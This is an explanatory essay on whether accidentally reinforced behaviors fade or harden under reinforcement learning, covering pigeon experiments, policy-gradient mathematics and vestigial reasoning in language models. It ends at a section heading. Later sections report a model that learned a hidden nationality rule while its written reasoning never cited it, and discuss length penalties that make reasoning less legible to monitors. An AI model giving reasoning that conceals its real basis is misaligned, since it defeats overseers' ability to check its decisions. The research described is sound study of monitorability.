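# Whether accidentally reinforced behaviors wash out or harden into stable habits in reinforcement learning

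## How a behavior gets reinforced by accident, and what "washing out" can mean

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, by rewarding it for what it does. Whatever the agent did before a reward becomes more likely, including things that had no part in earning it. A program that writes a pointless phrase and then solves an arithmetic problem will tend to write the phrase again. Accidental reinforcement is an update that makes a behavior more likely because it occurred alongside reward, even though it didn't cause the reward. Researchers disagree about what happens to these behaviors over long training. Some think the accidental updates cancel out, since the pointless phrase appears before failures as well as successes, while others think some of the behaviors survive and harden into habits.

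### Pigeons fed by a clock

Psychologists studied accidental reinforcement first. B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes eight pigeons, kept hungry at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, that each spent a few minutes a day in a cage with a food hopper. A clock swung the hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every fifteen seconds, regardless of what the bird did. Six birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. None of these movements had appeared in any strength before the regular feeding began.

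Skinner described a loop in which a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food arrives. One bird, fed once a minute, began by moving its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this grew into a hop from its right foot to its left. Skinner then stopped the feedings, and the bird hopped more than 10,000 times without food before the hopping all but stopped. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. After a second period without food, however, the bird responded to renewed feeding by developing a different habit, a walk around the cage, and the hop never came back. This is only one bird, but it is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, since a fixed instinct should have returned in the same form.

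Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure for far longer. Four pigeons, kept at 80 percent of their normal weight, received two seconds of grain either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, with 64 deliveries in each daily session. Each bird went through 72 to 137 sessions, or roughly 4,600 to 8,800 free deliveries. An observer recorded the birds' behavior second by second, using sixteen categories.

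In the end, all four birds pecked at the wall that held the feeder just before food came. Turning, wing flapping and similar behaviors survived mainly in the early part of the interval, when food was never due. Three of the four had spent most of their first sessions with their heads in the feeder opening, and this was the behavior that most often coincided with food. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly. In one bird the change came between the seventh and eighth sessions, and pecking took over without having occurred in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag allowed that chance pairings might explain a passing effect but found them less convincing as the cause of a lasting one. They compared the idea to breeding white mice for twenty generations, with no selection for color, and then attributing the white offspring to "accidental selection."

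Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, listed differences between the two experiments in hunger, interval, feeding time and the birds' past experience, and estimated that Skinner ran perhaps one or two sessions. Their own pigeons, fed every fifteen seconds for twenty sessions, behaved like one another, stepping, bobbing and bumping along the feeder wall but not pecking. Timberlake and Lucas also trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles before switching them to free food. This training should have favored those habits, but both gave way to the same bobbing and stepping. In another group, the usual patterns returned after twelve sessions without food, whereas Skinner's bird had developed a new one. Skinner was not persuaded, and in his later book *Upon Further Reflection* he reported having repeated the demonstration many times, with a ritual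 whose form nobody could predict.

On balance, the evidence suggests that accidental reinforcement is not the main cause of what pigeons end up doing. This does not show that the effects of accidental reinforcement cancel out over time. Pigeons have instinctive feeding movements, and frequent food seems to trigger these whatever the bird was doing before, so an instinct may replace an accidental habit even if the effects that produced the habit never cancel out. Accidental reinforcement can be studied on its own in a learner with no instincts.

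### One behavior, one number

In machine learning, the reward is a number that scores an attempt, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent chooses its actions according to its policy, which here is a set of probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task; for a language model, it is all the text from the prompt to the final answer. Policy-gradient methods change the policy by sampling a rollout and comparing its reward with a baseline, which is often an average of recent rewards. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Training makes the actions in the rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

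Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out this family of methods under the name REINFORCE. For one yes-or-no behavior the rule is short enough to work by hand. Let p be the probability that the behavior occurs on a given attempt. Training does not adjust p directly but a number x, the logit, which sets p through

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

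When x is 0, p is 0.5; a large positive x makes the behavior nearly certain and a large negative x makes it very rare. After each attempt the update is

x ← x + α(r − b)(a − p),

where a is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not, r is the reward, b is the baseline, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps.

Suppose the agent writes a useless phrase half the time, so p = 0.5. On one attempt it writes the phrase and gets the answer right for unrelated reasons, so r = 1. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, x rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and p goes from 0.5 to about 0.506. If the agent had succeeded without the phrase, x would have fallen by 0.025. Ten such accidents in a row would raise p only to about 0.56. A single accident therefore has little effect, and the argument is about how accidents add up. The same rewarded occurrence raises x more when the behavior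 is rare, by 0.045 at p = 0.1 compared with 0.005 at p = 0.9.

The update depends on whether the phrase occurred and what the reward was, not on whether the phrase caused the reward. Only repeated samples can distinguish a phrase that helps from one that does nothing, because the helpful phrase goes with higher reward on average. A behavior is reward-neutral if doing it or not doesn't change expected reward under the current policy.

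### Why useless words share in the credit

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), often thousands in one rollout, and commonly receives a single reward at the end. Williams had already studied this kind of problem. The update adds up the contributions of all the steps and multiplies the total by the one advantage, which, as Williams remarked, in effect spreads credit or blame evenly over all the steps before the reward. It also makes learning especially slow.

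The same thing happens in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method now common for training models to reason. GRPO samples several rollouts on the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient and proves that, when reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. If one of four attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the other three has −0.25. If only the correct attempt opened with "Let me think," the phrase gets 0.75, as much as the step that solved the problem. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same phrase as an example,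 alongside the calculation "23 + 45 = 68." If all four attempts open with the phrase, its four contributions cancel within the group, since 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.

Tokens that receive equal credit can still change in probability by different amounts, because the size of each step also depends on how likely the token already was, as in the one-logit model. Some methods also assign credit differently. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, estimates a separate advantage for each token. In principle, PPO can therefore avoid crediting filler, if its estimates are good enough to single it out.

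### Three meanings of "washing out"

People who expect accidental reinforcement to wash out may have any of three claims in mind.

One meaning of "washing out" is that accidents cancel on average across many runs. If a thousand copies of the agent train from the same start on different random samples, the copies that picked up the phrase will balance those that lost it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reason this way about training on random rewards. Because no policy is better than any other, the performance curve, averaged over runs, should be flat. The claim is about the expected change, meaning the average update over all the samples the agent might have drawn, which is zero for a reward-neutral behavior. Every single run can still produce a strong habit, since one run that ends with p at 0.9 and another that ends at 0.1 average to 0.5.

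A stronger claim is that the effect of a single accident decays within a run, so that the 0.025 gained early in training is gone by the end. Anyone who plans to use one trained model, rather than the average of a thousand, needs this claim to be true. The hopping of Skinner's bird faded in a similar way once the food stopped, though this took 10,000 hops. But the one-logit rule has no term that pulls x back toward its starting value. Later accidents may offset the earlier one or add to it.

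"Washing out" can also mean that the behavior disappears because it lowers reward. Suppose the phrase lowers the average reward by 0.02, perhaps because the designers penalize length. At p = 0.5, the expected change in x is then 0.1 × 0.25 × (−0.02), or −0.0005 per update, so it takes about fifty updates to undo one accidental reinforcement. That is slow, but the expected change is always negative. The removal of a behavior that lowers reward is no evidence about what happens to reward-neutral behaviors.

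The dispute often depends on which of these meanings people have in mind. Caleb Biddulph's essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that the written reasoning of trained language models contains many useless passages, which stay because nothing in training pushes the model to drop them. A commenter replied that training with a length penalty would mostly eliminate them. Biddulph agreed, and had already said so in a footnote. The two positions are compatible because the essay's claim was about passages that training doesn't penalize.

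Even with the meanings of "washing out" separated, people disagree on three points. The first is whether a neutral behavior returns to its old frequency after an accident has shifted it, or wanders under sampling noise, which is called random drift. The second is whether the behavior is neutral at all, since a phrase that looks idle may use up length or help the model in some way that is hard to see. The third is whether the update is unbiased. The average update is zero under the plain rule given above, but practical algorithms alter that rule, for instance by clipping large updates, so they may favor some behaviors even when the rewards do not.

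The outcome also depends on whether the agent keeps trying the alternative. An agent that always writes the phrase never observes the reward it would get without it, and as p approaches 1, the factor (a − p) shrinks toward zero, so x hardly moves. Williams described a simple two-action rule that has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action, even though its expected change always favors the better one. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE methods in general carry a similar risk, though typically a small one.

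## The case that accidents average out

The case rests on a calculation that takes one line. In the one-logit rule, an attempt changes x by α(r − b)(a − p). Suppose that neither the reward r nor the baseline b has anything to do with whether the behavior occurred. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

mean of (r − b)(a − p) = (mean of r − b) × (mean of a − p) = (mean of r − b) × 0 = 0.

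The second factor is zero because a is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which makes its mean p.

Suppose a model writes a useless phrase on 20 percent of its attempts and succeeds half the time whether or not it includes the phrase. With b = 0, only successes change x. One attempt in ten succeeds with the phrase and raises x by 0.8α. Four in ten succeed without it, and each lowers x by 0.2α. The increases are four times as large as the decreases but happen a quarter as often, so the average change per attempt is 0.08α − 0.08α = 0.

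The result doesn't need full independence. Let m₁ be the mean reward when the behavior occurs and m₀ the mean reward when it does not. Occurrences contribute p(1 − p)(m₁ − b) to the average and non-occurrences contribute −p(1 − p)(m₀ − b), so

expected change in x = αp(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The expected change does not depend on the baseline. It is zero when the two means are equal, even if the phrase makes the reward more variable, and otherwise has the same sign as their difference.

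Accidental updates average out with any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, even a bad guess. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact for choices among many actions. The baseline does affect the noise. If the model succeeds on 90 percent of attempts, the mean of (r − b)² is 0.9 with b = 0 but 0.09 with b = 0.9, so a good baseline cuts the variance of the accidental updates to a tenth. It can also make updates less aggressive. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) found that this keeps one related algorithm from settling on a worse action.

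A baseline that depends on the action can bias the updates for a neutral phrase. Suppose a learned estimate predicts a reward of 0.6 after the phrase and 0.5 without it, when the true average is 0.5 in both cases. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the expected change is then 0.1 × 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.0025 per update, and the phrase steadily disappears. GRPO's group average includes the attempt's own reward, but this changes only the size of the step and doesn't introduce the same bias. Oertell and colleagues describe RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the earlier example of one success in four attempts, RLOO gives advantages of 1 and −1/3, and GRPO's 0.75 and −0.25 are three quarters of these.

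### A phrase inside a long rollout

In a language model, the phrase is one choice among thousands. Let h be the prompt and everything the model has written up to the point where it either writes the phrase or continues without it, and let p(h) be the probability of the phrase at that point. This choice contributes (R − b)(a − p(h)) to the update, where R is the reward at the end of the rollout. For a fixed h, if the model earns the same average reward with the phrase as without it, the earlier calculation applies and the contribution averages zero. If this holds for every h, the contribution also averages zero across all h, and so does the sum of contributions when the phrase could appear in several places. The baseline b may depend on h, as long as it does not depend on what follows. The phrase may also change the rest of the answer, as long as the average reward stays the same.

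The calculation leaves out side effects between choices. In a neural network, the same weights set the probabilities of many choices, so an update to a choice that does affect reward can also change the phrase's probability. The average change is also exactly zero only for x. The curve that turns x into p bends, so equal steps up and down in x don't quite cancel in p. At p = 0.1, with α = 0.1, a success rate of one half and b = 0.5, p rises by an average of about 0.000008 per update. One rewarded occurrence raises it by about 0.004, about 500 times as much.

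### Noise around a course set by reward

An average of zero does not by itself make accidents harmless, because a long series of them can add up. The mathematics of such sums, stochastic approximation, goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. One of their applications was to experiments in which each trial gives only a yes or a no. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the dose of a drug at which half of the animals respond. After each trial the experimenter lowers the dose if the animal responded and raises it if not:

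xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + sₙ(0.5 − yₙ),

where yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 for none, and sₙ is the size of the nth step. Robbins and Monro proved that the dose approaches the right level from any starting point if the steps meet two conditions:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite, and s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … is finite.

If the steps had a finite sum, a search that began too far away could never reach its target. (The proof uses a slightly stronger version of this condition.) The condition on the squares keeps the total noise finite, because variances of independent errors add and each trial's error has a variance proportional to the square of its step. Constant steps fail this second condition, but steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64.

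The proof tracks the mean squared distance from the target. On each trial, noise increases this distance in proportion to the square of the step size, and the pull of the average response toward the target reduces it in proportion to the step size. The noise adds only a finite total, while the pull continues as long as any distance remains, so the distance shrinks to zero even after an unlucky start.

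This argument applies to accidental reinforcement only if x has a target, with the average response below the desired value on one side of the target and above it on the other. For a reward-neutral behavior, the expected change is zero at every x, so only noise moves x. Shrinking steps still limit how far it moves. With step size αₙ = 1/n, rewards of 0 or 1 and a baseline b = 0.5, each update has a variance of at most 0.0625αₙ², and the total variance can't exceed about 0.10. The standard deviation of x is then at most about 0.32, and a change of that size would raise p from 0.5 to about 0.58. The behavior's probability settles, but at a value that depends on which accidents occurred.

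The argument is different when the learning rate α is constant. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces the separate updates with a continuous process that has an average part and a random part, both multiplied by α. Lattimore believes this is a good approximation but does not prove it. After n updates, the average part has moved x by an amount of order αn, and the random part has moved it by an amount of order α√n, because independent errors partly cancel. Over a number of updates of order 1/α, the average movement stays about the same size however small α is, while the random movement is of order √α. As α shrinks, the noisy path therefore approaches the smooth path that the average update would follow.

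Suppose one phrase raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.6, another has no effect, and the model starts by writing each half the time. Let p be the probability of writing the useful phrase, x its logit, and α the learning rate. On average, x follows dx/dt = 0.2p(1 − p), where t is α times the number of updates. The solution is 2x + eˣ − e⁻ˣ = 0.2t, so p reaches 0.9 after about 66/α updates. After the same number of updates, the logit of the useless phrase has a standard deviation of roughly 2√α.

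| Learning rate α | Updates for the useful phrase to go from 50 to 90 percent | Typical change in the useless phrase, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 660 | 16 percentage points |
| 0.01 | about 6,600 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.001 | about 66,000 | 1.6 percentage points |

Averaging over a batch has a similar effect. With α = 0.1 and 100 independent rollouts behind each update, the model still needs about 660 updates to learn the useful phrase, but by then the useless one has typically moved by only 1.6 points. Robbins and Monro also considered taking a group of observations before each step. On this account, reward sets the direction of learning and accidents add noise. This seems to me the best argument for the view, and it applies to a single run as well as to an average over many.

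This result depends on how much the useful phrase helps. If it raised the success rate by only 0.02, the average path to 90 percent would take ten times as long, and at α = 0.1 the noise in x would have a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with an average movement of 2.2. The learning rate has to be well below the difference in reward for the effect of reward to outweigh the noise. The argument also holds only for a limited period of training. At α = 0.001, the useless phrase's logit would reach a standard deviation of 1 after roughly 16 million updates.

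### Convergence to the best action

Several theorems remove the limit on training time. They concern bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with its own average reward. A softmax policy gives every action a logit and picks it with a probability proportional to e raised to that logit. With two actions, this reduces to a single yes-or-no choice. Mei and colleagues proved that the policy gradient, with a small enough constant learning rate, makes the probability of the best action approach 1 from any starting point. This happens with probability one, so the result applies to individual runs. The average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

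Constant steps break the second Robbins–Monro condition, but the noise doesn't prevent convergence, because it fades along with the expected change. As the policy becomes nearly certain of one action, the factor corresponding to (a − p) is almost always close to zero. The probability of any action also falls no faster than 1/t, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent keeps trying every action forever. Mei and colleagues simulated bandits with ten actions in which the best action started with a probability of only 2 or 3 percent. Its probability eventually approached 1, after long stretches with little progress.

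This theorem allows only tiny learning rates. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, proved convergence to the best action for any constant learning rate. They tested a problem with four actions, using rates from 1 to 1,000 and ten runs at each rate. The earlier theorem would have required a rate below about 0.00007 for this problem. All the runs at 1 and 10 converged quickly, but after a million steps, one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best action. Those four runs could still converge eventually, but in practice training has to stop at some point.

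The choice of algorithm matters too. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) showed a weaker form of convergence for the ordinary policy gradient, with noise-free rewards, while two faster variants could settle permanently on a worse action. Sharing parameters between actions can also keep training from reaching the best one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) described each action by a few features and let the policy learn only a weight for each feature. In one example with four actions, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, training reaches the best action from every starting point. Swapping the features of the second and third actions makes training fail from some starting points, even without noise. The paper's convergence guarantee requires that some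 weighting of the features rank the actions in the same order as their rewards.

These results strongly support the view that accidents average out when the reinforced behavior lowers reward. A worse action may gain a large lead by accident, but under the conditions of the theorems it eventually loses that lead.

### Ties between actions

The convergence results do not cover reward-neutral behavior. Both theorems for noisy rewards, and the extension to shared features, assume that no two actions have the same average reward. The 2021 result assumes a single best action. A useless phrase violates these assumptions by creating a tie, since the model can solve the problem equally well with or without it. *Small steps no more* lists removing the no-ties assumption as an open question, though it predicts that the algorithm will work without it. Even if it does, earning the highest reward would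 not determine which of two tied actions the agent ends up with.

Mei and colleagues describe ties as "self-reinforcing." Suppose two actions earn 1 and a third earns 0, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update raises the first action's logit by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012 and the second's by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009. The first action's lead widens because the policy picks it more often, even though the two actions are equally good.

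This doesn't contradict the zero-change result. The first action is not strictly reward-neutral, because an agent that doesn't take it will sometimes take the bad third action. If all three actions earned the same reward, each one's advantage would average zero and the first action's lead would not tend to grow. So one of several equally good ways to solve a problem can become more likely while training is still removing the bad ways, but a separate yes-or-no choice about a useless phrase has no expected change.

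Near-ties cause trouble as well. Lattimore studied a case with two nearly equal best actions and many much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, of the order of the squared gap between the two best or less, training "picks a winner" between them at random while it eliminates the rest. With only two actions the requirement is milder. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, showed that the learning rate must stay below roughly the gap in average reward to keep the total loss growing only logarithmically on every such problem. (They also report a potential issue with the 2023 theorem of Mei and colleagues, and repair it for two actions.)

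They ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 steps each, with two actions whose average rewards were 0.1 and 0. When the learning rate was half the gap between those averages, 0.06 percent of runs lost more reward than choosing at random would have. When it was five times the gap, 15.5 percent did. The smaller the gap, the smaller the learning rate has to be to stay safe, as in the phrase example above. When the gap is zero, reward can't determine which action the agent comes to prefer, however small the constant learning rate.

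### Averages, small steps and unbiased updates

Oertell and colleagues expect training on random rewards to produce a flat average curve, which is the averaging argument in its simplest form. They write that "there is no direction one can change the policy that would change performance." Their prediction follows from the zero-change proof, apart from small effects of curvature. For a single run, the small-step argument limits how far the policy is likely to stray, but only for a specified learning rate and number of updates.

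Oertell and colleagues also restrict their prediction to algorithms whose average update equals the true policy gradient, such as RLOO. Their experiments test whether departures from that gradient, such as those caused by clipping in PPO and GRPO, matter.

Another departure from the theory involves discounting, which many reinforcement-learning programs use to count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the algorithms in a popular software library and found that all the implementations left out one of the discount factors that the theory requires. Without that factor, the average update is not the gradient of any function, so the usual convergence guarantee does not apply. Nota and Thomas constructed a problem in which training with this update ends at the worst possible policy. The error does not arise in programs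 that don't discount rewards.

If the phrase leaves the discounted reward unchanged, its own part of the update still averages zero, so the omission makes no difference to that part. But a phrase that merely delays a positive reward lowers that reward's discounted value, so the phrase tends to disappear.

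## The case that accidents become habits

People who expect accidents to become habits accept that the average update for a reward-neutral phrase is zero. But they point out that if training has already made a useless phrase common, whether by luck or because the phrase used to help, an average update of zero won't remove it.

### Limited exploration

The convergence theorems guarantee that the agent eventually learns the best action because they assume it never completely stops trying any action. Some AI safety researchers reply that no real training involves this much exploration. Their example is a drug that would be enormously rewarding but is on the other side of the world. A learner that met the theorems' conditions would eventually have to travel there and take it. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and a robot that tried every action even once would soon wreck itself.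 On this view, each reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and the altered policy then produces the next samples. What training happened to reinforce early therefore affects what the agent tries later, and the agent may never reach the most rewarding behavior.

Suppose a model would do better with an unusual method that it now uses in one rollout in a million. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the chance that the method appears at least once is about 10 percent. If early accidental reinforcement of another method lowers the unusual method's logit by 1, that chance falls below 4 percent.

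Critics answer that a policy's higher reward is a good reason to expect training to find it, and that a language model already tries many approaches before reinforcement learning begins. This argument works well for common behaviors that lower reward, as long as the model sometimes leaves them out, but it doesn't apply to behaviors that don't affect reward.

### Passages that used to help

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains why Caleb Biddulph stopped assuming that reinforcement learning would make written reasoning as efficient as possible, with every token useful. Training reinforces high-scoring attempts without any analysis of why they scored well. Biddulph compares it to evolution, which wired the retina backwards and left animals with organs they no longer use.

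The essay describes two ways of getting the answer that compete during training. A model can write out the right reason and then follow it, or it can learn to go straight from the prompt to the answer. Early in training, writing the reason makes a correct answer more likely, so the model does it more often. Once the model can answer directly, writing the reason brings no extra reward and stops becoming more common. Whatever mix of reasoning the model has at that point is, in Biddulph's phrase, "ossified forever."

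The one-logit rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the correct response to a loan application is to approve it, and the model does so 80 percent of the time after writing "the deficit is small" but 50 percent of the time otherwise. If it writes the phrase on 20 percent of attempts and α = 0.1, the expected change in x is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0048 per attempt. On the average path, the phrase reaches 50 percent after about 220 attempts. If the model has by then learned to approve such applications with or without the phrase, the expected change falls to zero and the phrase stays near 50 percent, apart from noise. If the model takes twice as long to learn this, the phrase reaches 80 percent. Two models could therefore end up equally accurate but write the phrase at different rates, even though it no longer improves the accuracy of either.

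Biddulph argues that training keeps patterns that correlated with reward even if they didn't cause it. I think this goes slightly too far. At each point in a rollout, the model chooses its next words at random according to its policy, which amounts to a small randomized experiment. If attempts with a phrase get more reward on average than attempts that continue from the same point without it, then the phrase, or something the model writes because of it, is raising the reward. A phrase may also be more common on easy prompts, but the factor (a − p) removes that kind of correlation from the phrase's own average update. The argument is therefore most convincing for phrases that were useful at first, as the word "vestigial" suggests.

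Some writers on AI borrow another term from evolution, "spandrel", for meaningless words that models repeat in their reasoning. In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of a trait that selection favored. Suppose a model reasons well, repeats a word several times without any benefit, and then gets the answer right. The update strengthens both the reasoning and the repetition, so the repetition may recur when the model reasons similarly. This is an example of hitchhiking, in which a behavior that reward doesn't target rises or falls because it occurs with something that reward favors. But once the model has learned the good reasoning, attempts with and without the repetition earn the same reward, so the expected change in the repetition itself is zero. The repetition can still spread by luck, or because the weights that produce the good reasoning also make it more likely.

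In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of association by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and rewarding only correct answers and proper format. Even early in training, correct rollouts repeated their answers somewhat more often than wrong rollouts on the same prompt. As accuracy improved, words about checking became more frequent both before and after the correct answer first appeared. Wei and colleagues attribute this to GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. That doesn't fully explain the increase, because GRPO also penalizes every token in a wrong rollout equally. The extra checking may have helped a little, or it may have increased along with checking that did help.

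### The loan-approval experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a report of preliminary work by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They gave the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct invented applications for a $5,000 loan, each listing the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

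Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per application and ran for 300 steps. The model could earn up to 2 points for a correct recommendation, up to 0.5 for a valid one, and up to another 0.5 for putting the reasoning and the recommendation in the required places. It learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it about 99.5 percent of the time on 2,000 new applications.

The model's reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, mostly in a summary of the application. But the rest of the text changed with nationality. For a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, it described the deficit as a minor concern when he was Canadian and the risk of default as relatively high when he was American.

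Arditi and colleagues also tried hidden rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before training, they measured how strongly the model's citing an attribute as a reason correlated with a correct recommendation. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. Biddulph explains the pattern by comparing two rules about net income. If the rule is to approve applicants who earn more than they spend, the model's ordinary reasoning about income leads to the right answer. If the rule is the reverse, the same reasoning leads to the wrong answer, so training favors text that ignores income or plays it down.

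This result fits the idea that reasoning spreads only while it affects the answer. That idea would also explain why most of the changes were modest even though the model's recommendations changed almost completely. The evidence is not very precise, because another language model judged whether each response used the attribute, and Arditi and colleagues found such use hard to define.

### Answering without the reasoning

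If the reasoning is vestigial, the trained model should do nearly as well without it. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the model begin its response with the recommendation. The model followed the nationality rule 73.6 percent of the time with the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and 81.3 percent of the time with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

Biddulph concludes that the model can do the task without its reasoning "most of the time." But since about half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would score about 50 percent. Without its reasoning, the model kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing with the original instructions and a little under two thirds with the new ones.

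Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written its reasoning first during training. The two scores give this some support, because changing the instructions recovered almost 8 points. They don't show that a model used to answering directly would recover the other 18. Even if unfamiliarity explains the whole gap, the reasoning isn't reward-neutral under the trained policy. Leaving it out under the original instructions lowers accuracy by 26 points, or reward by about half a point per application. A habit can therefore also last because the model does badly without it, even if the only reason is lack of practice.

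Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model's recommendation depends a good deal on its written reasoning, even when the prompt calls for a different answer. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning as it was and had the model recommend again. The rule now required the opposite answer, but about 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same.

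A commenter suggested that nationality settles the answer before the model writes anything, and that the reasoning is an excuse that also stores the answer. The model would then read the answer from its reasoning because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. The commenter expected longer or more varied training to remove this dependence. Arditi agreed that the reasoning stores the answer, then repeated the test but let the model add to the reasoning before answering. 75 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37 percent did. So the model can get the answer from the prompt or from its own text, and it relies on both. I think "redundant" describes this reasoning better than "vestigial," although individual sentences in it may well be useless.

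Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided the problem of an unfamiliar prompt by training separate models to answer directly from the start. They used 40 puzzle-like tasks and mainly a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They measured how much the reasoning mattered in the models that did reason by cutting it off at successive points and checking how much the probability of the final answer changed. The reasoning came to matter less during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and by the end it hardly mattered on 18.

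On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and gave an outside reader little help in finding it, the models that answered directly did about as well as those that reasoned, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned led by 18 points. Confusion caused by the cuts can't easily explain the low importance scores, since a confused model would change its answers and make the reasoning look more important. So on some tasks, models do keep writing reasoning they don't need. Biddulph's account of a lost function fits only the tasks where the reasoning became less important, because in some cases it had never mattered much.

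Yu and colleagues also added a bonus for reasoning that affected the answer. Training with the bonus produced such reasoning with little change in accuracy, so rewarding only correct answers does little to favor useful over useless reasoning when both lead to the same answers.

### A penalty on length

The main objection to Biddulph's argument is still that developers can penalize length. The commenter who raised it limited it to cases with strong pressure to be brief, prompts like those in training, and rewards based only on the outcome. Biddulph agreed, but the essay advises against a length penalty because it could teach models to hide more reasoning in fewer words. Biddulph added that a penalty would probably leave no reasoning at all in the loan task. Unneeded reasoning still gives some evidence, though unreliable, of how the model used to reach its answers.

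How much text a penalty removes varies widely. Wei and colleagues added one to GRPO for three models that already wrote long reasoning, and the models still used 94 to 98 percent of their original reasoning tokens. For two of the three, plain GRPO gave shorter reasoning than GRPO with the penalty. Their more targeted method cut off correct rollouts shortly after the answer appeared and taught the model to prefer the shorter version. This reduced reasoning to 72 to 78 percent of its original length and kept average accuracy within a point of the original models'. About a quarter of the text was therefore unnecessary, and the general penalty left most of it in place.

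Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, got much larger reductions in reasoning length with the same type of penalty, which compares each rollout's length with the lengths of others on the same prompt. The penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent, while Wei and colleagues had found a reduction of only about 4 percent for that model. The two groups trained differently and measured length on different tasks, so the effect of a length penalty evidently isn't fixed.

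Lewis-Lim and colleagues also provide evidence on Biddulph's warning. They tested whether a second model, reading only the reasoning, could tell when a misleading cue had changed the answer. For cues about the user's opinions, the second model did about as well after training as before, even when the reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. It did much worse with misleading hints in medical questions, but only under the tightest length limit. Under that limit, Qwen3-8B often left out the hint and gave an ordinary clinical argument for the same answer. This omission is not a hidden code, but it makes the reasoning less informative in a similar way.

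Luc Feron and a co-author found the opposite effect in *side effects of length penalty in rl*. After models were trained on mathematics with a length penalty, their answers to multiple-choice questions more often acknowledged relying on a hint. About 59 percent of the increase at the strongest penalty could not be explained by shorter responses.

A length penalty can also remove reasoning that the model needs. In the same experiments, one model's accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94 to 84 percent after training with the penalty. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time instead of word by word. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy in mathematics and programming was highest at an intermediate length.

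## Whether a neutral behavior returns to where it started

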